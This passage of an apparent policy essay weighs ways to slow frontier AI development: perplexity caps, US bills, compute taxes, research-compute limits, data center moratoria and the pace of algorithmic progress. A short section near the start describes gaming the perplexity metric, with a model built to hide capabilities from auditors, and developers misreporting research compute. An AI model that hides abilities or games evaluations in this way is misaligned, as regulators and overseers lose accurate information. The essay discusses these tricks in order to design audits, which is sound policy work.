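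This is one of the main objections in Anthropic's reply. On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work with other developers on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. As Lorica reports, Anthropic warns that companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also spend the delay finding better ways to train models.

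Comparing companies' models is also difficult because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the next word a probability of one quarter. The first treats the word as one token, so its perplexity is 4. The second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, so its perplexity per token is 2, even though both models predict the word equally well. Davidmanheim says Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing perplexity per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this isn't hard. Measuring uncertainty per character on the same text would remove this distortion.

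Deliberate cheating would be harder to correct. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is highly capable but never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity on normal text would be infinite because it gives zero probability to some tokens that occur there. An auditor would easily spot that trick, but subtler versions might look like ordinary design choices. The paper calls for independent auditors to read the training code, inspect the data and try to bring out any hidden abilities.

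They support the proposal anyway, as a first standard that companies could improve. They worry more about an overhang of better methods that developers would discover but leave unused until the limit rose or someone broke it. They would prefer to limit algorithmic progress as well, or to restrict how much compute companies use for research.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), criticizing an earlier OpenAI policy proposal, says there are no agreed methods for measuring several of the most important dangers of AI. These include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Tests of such dangers might be a more direct basis for a limit than perplexity, but a law that used them now would leave regulators to define the measures later, perhaps with help from the companies they regulate.

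### What current US bills would allow

The main bills before Congress focus more on what AI systems can do than on how many FLOP it takes to train them. None had become law by early December 2026.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. The bill would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Violations could lead to civil penalties, and states could adopt stricter rules. The government would also gain emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. This power is much narrower than MIRI's cap because officials would need grounds to believe that a particular model was dangerous.

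*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that, beyond emergency action, the discussion draft would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Regulators might be able to use this power to slow development before an emergency. They would still need to measure capability growth, which brings back the problems with perplexity and other tests. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

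The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is much stricter. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on September 3, 2026, and introduced it later that month. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, the bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence and direct the United States to seek international agreements against it. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. The length of the pause would depend largely on how quickly the government set up that regulator.

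The bill's definition of superintelligence could make the ban very broad. Sponsors Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Current models already match people at many kinds of mental work, so courts might have to decide whether the ban covers them. The definition also includes systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A regulator would struggle to test for that ability safely, which is one of MIRI's reasons for setting limits in FLOP.

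Sanders had already proposed restricting the supply of computing. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced on March 25, would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passed laws to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Existing data centers would remain available for training.

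## Would a tax or a limit on research compute work better than a cap?

A tax sets the extra cost of training but, unlike a cap, doesn't fix the amount. In the earlier example, a tax of $280 million per 10^26 FLOP had the same effect as a set of tradable permits, but only because the government knew that the next company in line would pay up to $500 million for the computing. If the government had underestimated and the true figure were $700 million, that company would pay the rent and the tax and train anyway. Under the cap, the same mistake would raise the price of a permit to $480 million and leave the amount of training unchanged.

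### Prices versus quantities

*Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), by the economist Martin Weitzman, compares the damage done by setting a tax at the wrong level with the damage done by setting a cap at the wrong level. A government with perfect information could get the same result with either. In practice, governments don't know exactly what it costs companies to use less compute, and they can't revise a rule for some time after setting it.

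Whether a tax or a fixed limit works better depends on how steeply harm rises. If each additional unit of an activity does about the same harm, the government should charge for that harm and let companies, which know their own costs, decide how much to do. If harm rises steeply past some point, even a small excess could be disastrous, so the government should fix the quantity.

Suppose a government wants companies to do ten units of training a year, each of 10^26 FLOP, and expects a tax of $300 million per unit to achieve this. Companies do one unit more or less for every $50 million change in what training costs or is worth to them. The government has misjudged the value of training by $100 million per unit, but doesn't know in which direction. Under the tax, companies do either eight units or twelve. Under a cap, they do ten. The table shows how much worse each result is than a perfectly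 informed policy:

| How harm rises | Loss under the tax | Loss under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothly: every unit does $300 million of harm | $0 | $100 million |
| Steeply: the harm from one more unit climbs from zero at eight units to $300 million at ten and $600 million at twelve | $225 million | $25 million |

Weitzman's formula gives the difference between the two columns, which is the advantage of a tax, as σ²(*c* − *h*) / 2*c*². σ is the typical size of the government's error ($100 million), *c* is how quickly the value of another unit falls as companies do more ($50 million per unit), and *h* is how quickly the harm from another unit rises (zero in the first row, $150 million in the second). The tax is $100 million ahead in the first row and $200 million behind in the second. The formula assumes that both curves are roughly straight near the target.

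Weitzman gives the extreme case of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply the planes would be inefficient, since some airlines could do it more cheaply than others. But it would be better than naming a price and hoping that enough planes arrive.

### Catastrophe and job loss

On this reasoning, a cap suits catastrophic risks. A model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon is far more dangerous than one that nearly can, so the harm from a little more capability could be enormous. Nobody knows exactly how capable a model must be to do this, but Weitzman found that uncertainty about harm doesn't normally favor either a cap or a tax, because it makes both perform worse by the same amount.

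The case for fixing quantities is stronger, however, when harm tends to be high at the same time as holding back is expensive, which is probably true of AI. A breakthrough that makes training more profitable could easily make the resulting models more dangerous too. Under a flat tax, companies would respond by training more, just when the government most wanted them to train less.

A tax also works better when many independent firms pay it. The firms that can cut compute most cheaply make most of the cuts, and unexpected responses by individual firms partly cancel out. Both benefits are smaller here because only a few companies train frontier models, and they use similar chips and methods.

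Gradual job loss is a better fit for a tax. If companies use AI to replace slightly more workers than the government expected, the damage is probably only slightly greater. Climate change is similar, because one year's emissions add little to the carbon dioxide already in the atmosphere. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, calculated that a price on greenhouse gases would bring several times the net benefits of a fixed limit. The comparison would fail if layoffs came so quickly that they overwhelmed unemployment insurance or caused a financial crisis.

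Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, object that Weitzman considered only flat-rate taxes. A government could instead set a rate that rises with the expected harm. In the steep case above, a tax that climbed from zero at eight units to $600 million at twelve would lead companies to do 9.5 or 10.5 units, as a perfectly informed government would choose. Kaplow and Shavell describe a cap as a crude version of this tax, with a rate of zero up to the limit and a prohibitive rate beyond it. They acknowledge that when several companies cause the harm together, no company knows its final rate until all of them have reported what they did.

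For the worst risks, a tax and a cap would have almost the same effect. Suppose a training run had a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. Even at $1 million per life, the expected harm would be $8 trillion. No company could pay a tax equal to that harm, so the tax would work as a ban.

### A limit on all research compute

Felipe Calero, who writes as felipecalerof, proposed a combination of caps and taxes in June 2026. It has three parts:

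- **A hard cap** on the compute each company can use for research in a year, including experiments and failed runs.
- **A progressive tax** on research compute just below the cap.
- **A separate cap on any single training run**, as a backstop.

The hard cap is meant for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as losing control of a model. The tax is meant for wider disruption that grows more gradually and that society needs time to adjust to.

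The main reason to regulate research compute is that final training runs use only about 10% of a developer's total, and most improvements in training methods come from the other 90%. A rule that halved the size of OpenAI's final runs in 2024 would have directly affected less than 5% of its research compute budget, and OpenAI could have used the freed compute for experiments.

The 10% figure comes mainly from OpenAI's spending in that year, and felipecalerof warns that the ratio could change. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact share, because Anthropic's 2026 models show that a company can advance the frontier without an especially large final run.

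The proposal leaves the tax rates open. If the cap allowed each company $5 billion worth of research computing a year, the government might charge nothing on the first $3 billion, 25% on the next billion and 100% on the last, doubling the cost of that last billion. A company at the cap would pay $1.25 billion in tax, and a start-up that used less than $3 billion would pay none. The tax would deter companies less as research became more valuable, but that would also relieve some of the overhang that builds up under a fixed cap.

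Companies could earn a higher cap by showing regulators that they can manage faster progress safely. That would give them a commercial reason to invest in safety, but it would also pressure regulators to accept weak evidence.

A research cap is harder to check than a limit on one large run, because the compute is spread across thousands of smaller jobs. An inspector could subtract the compute a company uses to serve customers from all the compute it controls, then compare the remainder with the company's records. felipecalerof would count anything whose output helps research, including AI services bought from other companies. A dishonest developer could still label research as customer use, but a huge training run would be harder to disguise, which is one reason for the backstop. The backstop would also stop a company from putting its whole annual allowance into one model.

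Company caps may also fail to slow the field as a whole, because ten companies that each stay within their limits can still learn from one another's published work. felipecalerof accepts that the government might then need to limit total research compute. It would have to divide that total among companies, and tradable permits are the usual way to do so.

### Why not trade permits?

Governments use cap-and-trade for carbon dioxide because a ton does the same harm wherever a factory emits it, but the harm from compute depends on how it is used. A start-up's 10^24 FLOP might go into a customer-service model, while the same amount at a leading developer might help automate AI research. Since the leader would probably pay more, trading would tend to move compute toward the most dangerous use. felipecalerof therefore thinks cap-and-trade is a poor fit for compute.

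*Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, a working paper that extends Weitzman's analysis, supports the general point. It finds that fixed limits can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods aren't perfect substitutes. When the benefits of controlling each good are independent, tradable limits are never the best of the three options. Two companies' research programs could fit that description if either might cause a catastrophe alone. The case for trading would be stronger if the danger depended only on total research worldwide.

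A progressive tax avoids part of this problem because the heaviest users pay more for each additional FLOP. But it still applies equally to dangerous and harmless experiments at the same company.

### Reserving compute for customers and safety

The AI Futures Project proposes regulating how each developer divides its compute. In its example, a company must use at least 70% to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. The company can keep buying chips and earning money from them, so the rule should cost it less than leaving the chips idle.

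The publication requirement exists because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from other research. A company that used its safety allowance to improve its models would pay the full cost and then have to share the results with its competitors. But publication could make the safety work less useful, since companies wouldn't want to run experiments on their secret production code. The group suggests starting at 5%, letting auditors approve some exceptions, and raising the share to 25% once the system seems to be producing safety research.

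Companies might also try to do research with compute meant for serving customers. A developer could pay another firm to run its model, generate training data and send the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data or training on data from their customers. Auditors with as much access as a senior employee would check whether companies divide their compute as they claim, and whistleblower protections would help expose false reports.

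To estimate the effects, the group assumes the rule starts when AI can fully automate software engineering. It also assumes that the published safety research improves capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the real allowance for capabilities is about 10%. Simulations with a modified version of the group's forecasting model suggest that cutting research compute tenfold would slow progress about sixfold, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. The slowdown is less than tenfold because better methods make up for some of the missing compute. The baseline is a company whose compute has stopped growing, so the estimate doesn't directly apply to one that is still expanding.

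OpenAI used about half its compute for research in 2025. Cutting that share to 10% would be a fivefold reduction, smaller than the one in the simulation. And because the limit is a percentage, research compute would grow again as the company bought more chips. If total compute doubled every year, research compute would return to its original level in a little over two years. An absolute cap, like the one felipecalerof proposes, doesn't have this weakness.

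The AI Futures Project itself criticizes the allocation rule because most of the delay comes at relatively low capability levels. An alternative would not limit compute but would let developers use only older models to assist their research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The group projects that this would allow faster progress than the allocation rule at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. It would also have more effect if AI began improving itself very quickly, because nine-month-old models would then be much further behind the newest ones. But auditors would have to recognize when an employee was using AI for AI research, which may be difficult when nearly all the company's software involves AI.

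The Institute for Progress (IFP) would wait for evidence before moving any compute. Analysts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research posed severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move computing and staff to customer applications or to making the research safer. This would avoid restricting work that turned out to be harmless, but it relies on someone noticing in time that a company has crossed a threshold.

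### Token taxes and other AI taxes

Most AI taxes under discussion in the United States are meant to raise money or help workers, and few would do much to slow frontier training. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options from fees on data centers' water use to a tax on layoffs, including some that governments have already adopted and others that nobody has formally proposed.

A token tax charges for the text and other data that AI models process. Representative Greg Casar has called for one, and Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator, wants to tax commercial use of AI to pay for apprenticeships, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). A tax only on tokens that companies sell would not cover research compute. It would affect research indirectly, by reducing the revenue that pays for it, and could encourage developers to move chips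 from serving customers to training.

A flat token tax isn't well suited to addressing unemployment either. The tax per token is the same for a cheap model that helps a nurse write notes as for one that replaces all the workers in an office. felipecalerof suggests a rate that rises with the model's capability, but only if evidence shows more capable models do more to replace workers. Regulators would need a reliable way to rank models by capability. If the rate were too high, businesses could switch to models they download and run themselves.

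Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed an excise tax on the electricity that data centers use. The tax would barely affect the cost of training, because electricity is a small part of that cost. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws about 1.4 kilowatts, which costs around 11 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even a tax that doubled the price of electricity would add about $27 million, or 4%, to the cost of the $660 million example run.

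Higher taxes on corporate profits would have no immediate effect on some leading developers. Ramzanali reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A tax on chips, computing equipment or cloud services would raise the cost of training more directly, but also the cost of every other use of that hardware.

Governments do more to make AI computing cheap than to make it expensive. Many states exempt data centers from sales tax, and federal law lets companies deduct the cost of equipment faster than it wears out. Ramzanali cites a count that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Not all of that was for AI, but a government that wanted more expensive compute could begin by removing the subsidies.

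Roll Call found little momentum for AI legislation in Congress in June 2026. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, opposed the taxes because "if you start to tax it, you slow it down," which is also why some safety advocates might support them. He expected development to move to China. Senator Josh Hawley, also a Republican, called the idea "not bad." Economists also object to the taxes, mainly because of concerns about efficiency.

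### Six-month pauses

In March 2023, more than 1,000 executives and researchers, including Elon Musk, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Their open letter, which Sanders' moratorium bill quotes, asked governments to impose a moratorium if companies didn't stop quickly. The companies didn't stop, and no government imposed a moratorium.

This pause would probably have come before the critical window. It also would have covered only large training runs, so developers could have spent the six months on experiments and then resumed training with better methods. It would therefore have slowed AI development less than a limit on research would.

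felipecalerof still sees a place for pauses. Stopping completely could be right if danger arrived abruptly, if there were no warning signs, or if preparation would take so long that merely slowing down wouldn't provide enough time. The AI Futures Project would use a temporary pause as a stopgap while the government set up something better. One version would require companies to spend all their compute on outside customers. The rule would be simple to state, and companies would keep their income, but engineers could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently.

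### Data center moratoria

A moratorium on data centers limits the supply of computing for every purpose, from predicting protein shapes to training frontier models. Leading developers already have enough chips for very large training runs, so a moratorium wouldn't prevent those. It would slow the growth of both research and inference, and each company would decide which to favor.

The federal bill is broader than its title suggests. The U.S. Senate text would ban upgrades to existing AI data centers as well as new construction, so a company might not be able to replace old chips with faster ones. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale," a phrase it doesn't define. It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts, enough for about 14,000 H100s, if they have the dense server racks or liquid cooling typical of AI.

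The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that expressly ended it. Those laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, ensure that the economic gains benefit workers, and prevent new data centers from raising electricity bills, harming the environment or receiving subsidies. They would also have to give nearby communities a veto. Congress could take years to agree, and the ban's length would depend as much on labor and energy policy as on progress in AI safety. To keep companies from building elsewhere, the bill would ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

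Turner Lee and West argue in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* that governments still need to hold the companies accountable. A moratorium alone sets no rules for which models a developer may train or how it should test them.

States and towns have gone further than Congress. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered the first statewide moratorium, which pauses new data centers that need more than 50 megawatts. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) reports that state officials will use the time to study data centers' effects on the electric grid, water, air and climate. Fourteen state legislatures had considered restrictions by then. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it.

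New York's pause lasts one year. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) found that AI advocates feared the pause would encourage Democrats elsewhere to add restrictions. The pause probably has little direct effect on frontier training. A data center just under the 50-megawatt limit could hold about 36,000 H100s, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in roughly three months at 35% of peak speed. Developers can also build in other states.

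Local bans on data center construction are spreading too. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause it (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). State lawmakers have also become less eager to attract data centers. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) counted 473 bills from the 2026 legislative sessions. About 11% would create or increase incentives, compared with 32% of the bills in an earlier survey.

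The moratorium has gained supporters in Congress but is still far from becoming law. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). A week later, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that the House energy committee was preparing to vote on data center legislation without a moratorium.

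Even milder measures have stalled. The House voted overwhelmingly to make state regulators consider charging data centers the full cost of their electricity (News From The States, *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck*, 2026). But at the end of September, Senate Democrats blocked the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill meant to shield consumers from data centers' energy costs (Sivak and Merino, *Dems deny GOP a midterm win by blocking Husted data center bill*, 2026).

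Democrats won control of both chambers in the November midterms, after a campaign in which data centers were a major issue. On November 17, a group of current and incoming House Democrats urged Congress to pass the moratorium (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). They included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the committee that decides which bills reach the House floor. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the energy committee, remained firmly opposed (Patteson and Merino, *Daily on Energy*, 2026). The bill expires with the current Congress in early January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. President Trump, whose administration has pushed for more data centers, could veto it.

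## How much time would a limit buy while algorithms improve?

Training methods improve every year, so any limit on compute gradually becomes less effective. A developer that can't afford a large training run today, or isn't allowed one, may get the same capability from a smaller run later. The delay depends mainly on how quickly the compute needed for that capability falls.

Suppose a capability takes *C* FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, it takes *C*/*g*^*t*. If a tax multiplies the price of compute by *m*, a developer with a fixed budget can buy only 1/*m* as many FLOP. It has to wait until the requirement has fallen by the same factor, which happens when *g*^*t* = *m*. The delay in years is therefore:

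*t* = ln(*m*) / ln(*g*)

If *g* is 3, doubling the price causes a delay of 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months. If *g* is 10, the delay is 3.6 months. The 50% tax in the earlier examples would cause a delay of 4.4 months if *g* is 3 and 2.1 months if *g* is 10.

The formula also applies to a cap. A developer limited to 10^24 FLOP can use a thousandth of the compute of a 10^27 FLOP run, so *m* is 1,000. The developer could match what 10^27 FLOP achieves today after about 6.3 years if *g* is 3, or 3 years if *g* is 10.

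Each additional year of delay requires multiplying the price by *g* again. If *g* is 10, a one-year delay requires a tenfold price increase, and a two-year delay requires a hundredfold increase. Ordinary taxes would therefore cause delays of months, while a delay of years would require a limit far below the frontier.

The fixed budget is the least realistic part of this calculation. Leading developers have increased their training compute about fivefold a year while their methods also improved. At *g* = 3, the two trends together raise effective compute, meaning actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency, about 15-fold a year. Doubling the price would delay a developer on that path by only about three months. A legal cap on FLOP doesn't weaken in this way, because cheaper chips and richer investors don't raise it. Under a cap, effective compute can grow only through better methods.

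The formula also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that methods improve equally fast for large and small runs and that the limit doesn't slow research into better methods.

### How fast is the requirement falling?

The usual estimate of *g*, about 3, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which compared about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and considered only pretraining. Recent estimates that include post-training are much higher.

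*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a LessWrong post from late 2025, examines models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of several scores on a combined index of tests, it measures how quickly the size of the smallest training run to reach that score fell. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

The rates for individual scores ranged from twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year, so neither figure is precise. One commenter thought the method was unreliable but agreed that threefold was too low. The author's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

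A direct comparison of two models in Alibaba's Qwen family gives a similar result. The newer model came out about seven and a half months after the older one and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to about a 40-fold reduction a year. However, the newer model writes many more tokens before it answers, so part of the saving in training is offset by the extra compute used for inference.

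These estimates measure catch-up, which is usually faster than progress at the frontier because other developers already know the capability is possible and can train smaller models on the leading model's answers. Catch-up is the right measure when a limit applies to one company or country and others keep training larger models. Under a worldwide cap, *g* would probably be lower because developers would have no new larger models to copy, though they could still copy the most capable models from before the cap.

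In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) mentions rumors of tenfold efficiency gains each year inside the leading companies. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. That figure describes the cost of using AI, which also falls when chips or inference methods improve, so it isn't a direct estimate of *g*.

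| Compute needed falls each year by | Delay from doubling the price | Delay from a thousandfold cut in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold (rumored at leading companies) | 3.6 months | 3.0 years |
| 20-fold (the LessWrong author's overall estimate) | 2.8 months | 2.3 years |
| 60-fold (the same author's weighted average) | 2.0 months | 1.7 years |

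At the fastest of these rates, better algorithms would still take more than a year and a half to offset a thousandfold cut in compute. They would offset a doubling of the price in about two months, less time than many training runs take.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

Pretraining at OpenAI has recently improved much faster than before. The record that Pachocki published in November 2026 shows how well 13 models since GPT-3.5 predicted code from OpenAI's codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 (about 2% a year in perplexity) and by about 0.156 a year after that (about 14%), which is 7.1 times as fast.

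Scaling laws would normally predict a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. If those laws still held, the logarithm of OpenAI's effective compute would have had to start growing at least seven times as fast. For example, a developer whose effective compute had been growing 1.5-fold a year would have needed it to grow about 17-fold a year.

This doesn't mean that *g* has risen by the same amount. OpenAI plotted the results against time, but Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wanted them plotted against training FLOP. Without the FLOP figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from larger runs. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that methods matter a great deal, but this evidence comes from a different company.

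The jump may also be a one-time catch-up. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as the product of two years of research. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated improvements all at once and then used chips it hadn't been able to exploit before. On METR's fitted lines, log-perplexity fell by an average of about 0.05 a year over the whole four years. That is roughly twice the earlier rate, a much smaller acceleration than the jump alone suggests.

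Mowshowitz also reports doubts about the measurements. The researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact, and OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Mowshowitz thinks an artifact is possible but unlikely.

A few months of data can't establish a new long-term rate, but basing a law on the old rate would be risky. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of improvements in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. If *g* rose from 3 to 20, the time gained from a thousandfold cut would fall from more than six years to a little over two.

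Regulators could lower the cap as methods improved, but they would soon have to regulate very small projects. If *g* is 10, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^22 within two years to keep the same capabilities out of reach. MIRI's draft treaty lets anyone train models with less than 10^22 FLOP without permission.

### Would a limit slow the research itself?

Researchers need compute to find better methods, so a strict enough limit might also reduce *g*. If a limit halved the pace of improvement, so that one year's gains at the current pace took two years, every delay in the table would double.

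In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), MIRI researcher Peter Barnett investigated how much compute such discoveries take. Barnett cataloged 36 pretraining innovations in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, and in the earlier models they built on. For the paper behind each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP used to train all the models in it and separately calculated the combined speed of the researchers' chips. Some papers didn't report enough information for one or both figures.

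The experiments behind the transformer, the design used in nearly all of today's language models, took about 4×10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could repeat them in about 28 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations carry out the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers could test them with a negligible number of FLOP, without training a whole model. But some of the nine needed a lot of hardware. Researchers tested ZeRO, which divides training among many chips, on the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

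Barnett then counted how many innovations would have been possible under various caps. About half would have been possible if each project had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to hardware equivalent to eight H100s. Doubling either cap would make little difference, because the projects' requirements vary by many orders of magnitude. Barnett concludes that caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically and suggests combining them with other legal restrictions.

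However, the compute needed to develop innovations is rising. Among innovations that used a significant number of FLOP, the number grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware grew 2.14-fold a year. If these trends continue until 2028, the median innovation will need about 10^24 FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels, which are 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used for frontier models in 2025, might slow progress.

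The study probably understates how much compute researchers used. Published papers leave out failed experiments, and the count excludes earlier research and most of the later work needed to confirm that a method still helps in larger models. But researchers under a cap would have good reason to run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner. They might also look for other kinds of improvements that take less compute to develop.

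Barnett also couldn't see innovations that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic kept secret, and didn't study post-training, which has driven much of the progress since. The sample is somewhat biased because developers tend to adopt and cite their own work. For example, DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations cataloged for DeepSeek-V3.

Most importantly, the count gives every innovation equal weight. If the half that a cap would have prevented produced most of the gains, a cap would slow progress far more than Barnett's result suggests.

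### Gains that appear only at scale

Some methods help large models much more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern components from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the components they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Even with other improvements from published research, the total reduction was less than a factor of 100.

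Much of the missing improvement came from the transformer. It was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM, the design it replaced, at reaching an easy target, and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one that took more compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate these trends to the size of training runs in 2023 and can account for a 3,360-fold gain.

On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and a better balance between parameter count and training data account for 88% of that gain. The extrapolation is long, because the largest transformer tested had only 29 million parameters. It also depends on assumptions about how developers had previously chosen model sizes.

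If they are right, a good part of what looks like algorithmic progress came from growing compute budgets, so a cap would slow algorithmic progress as well as compute growth. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson and colleagues, 2025) gives scale less importance. It also classifies the transformer as an advance that depends on compute, but attributes a large share of progress to methods that help at any size. One example is FlashAttention, which reduces the time chips spend moving data to and from memory.

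*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) offers more direct evidence about small runs. Patel and Han combined public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP. Over those six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total gain of about 44 times, or 1.9 times a year. At that rate, efficiency gains would offset a doubling in the price of compute in 13 months.

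Patel and Han think the main benefit of better designs was making very large training runs possible. The data improvements might matter less in large models, which have enough capacity to learn from lower-quality text. Developers could also test many data improvements automatically, so AI might speed up that part of the research even under a cap.

These results give less support to a cap of 10^24 FLOP than to a very low one. A run of that size is 100,000 times larger than the biggest in Patel and Han's experiments, so it could benefit from many methods that barely help small models. Freezing training compute at its current level would have even less effect on *g*. In Davidson's invented example, a company measures a threefold annual gain while its runs are growing, but the gain would have been 2.5-fold if its runs had stayed the same size. At that lower rate, the delay from a thousandfold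 cut would rise from 6.3 years to 7.5.

Barnett's findings are compatible with the evidence on scale because a method can take little compute to invent and still need a huge training run to be useful. The transformer is the clearest case. Other ideas may be impossible to discover on small models. felipecalerof doubts that reasoning, in which a model works through a problem step by step before answering, would have worked meaningfully at the size of GPT-2, however much research compute people had used. A cap would delay discoveries that need large models. Researchers could still find the other methods under the cap, but would have to wait until it was lifted to benefit from them.

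### How far behind would a capped developer be?

The delay formula shows how long a small training run takes to match today's large one, but not how much less capable it is in the meantime. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the gap in capability eventually becomes small. Their model starts with a scaling law for a language model's loss, *L*:

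*L* = 1.7 + 1070 × *C*^(−0.155)

Here, *C* is effective compute. No amount of compute can remove the 1.7, which represents the unpredictable part of the text. Each tenfold increase in *C* removes about 30% of the remaining error, so each one brings a smaller absolute improvement than the last.

Suppose two developers each start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. Each year, the methods available to both become 2.8 times as efficient, and chips deliver 1.4 times as much computing per dollar. One developer keeps spending $1,000 per model, while the other increases its spending 3.57-fold each year. The difference in loss between their models peaks at about 0.20 after a little more than three years. By the tenth year it has fallen to 0.09, even though the second developer is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the first.

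The timing depends heavily on the scaling law. With an older version of the law, the gap would take about ten years to peak. Among actual models, the gap on a test of general knowledge and reasoning has narrowed between the best models and those that cost 50 cents to $1 per million tokens, but that reflects cheaper inference. When models were compared by training budget, the data were inconclusive, though the gap seemed constant or growing.

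Models with similar loss can also differ greatly in what they can do, as GPT-4o and o3 did despite having about the same pretraining loss. Leaders keep their advantage longer on tasks that require many correct steps in a row. Reinforcement learning can teach skills beyond imitating human text, and Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are unsure whether their model applies to systems trained that way. OpenAI's loss has also been falling faster recently rather than leveling off.

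If the gap does shrink, a cap would reduce capability by less than the number of forbidden FLOP suggests, but it would also prevent less harm. The length of the delay is still the better measure when a danger has a sharp threshold, because models on either side of the threshold may have nearly the same loss.

### What happens when a limit ends

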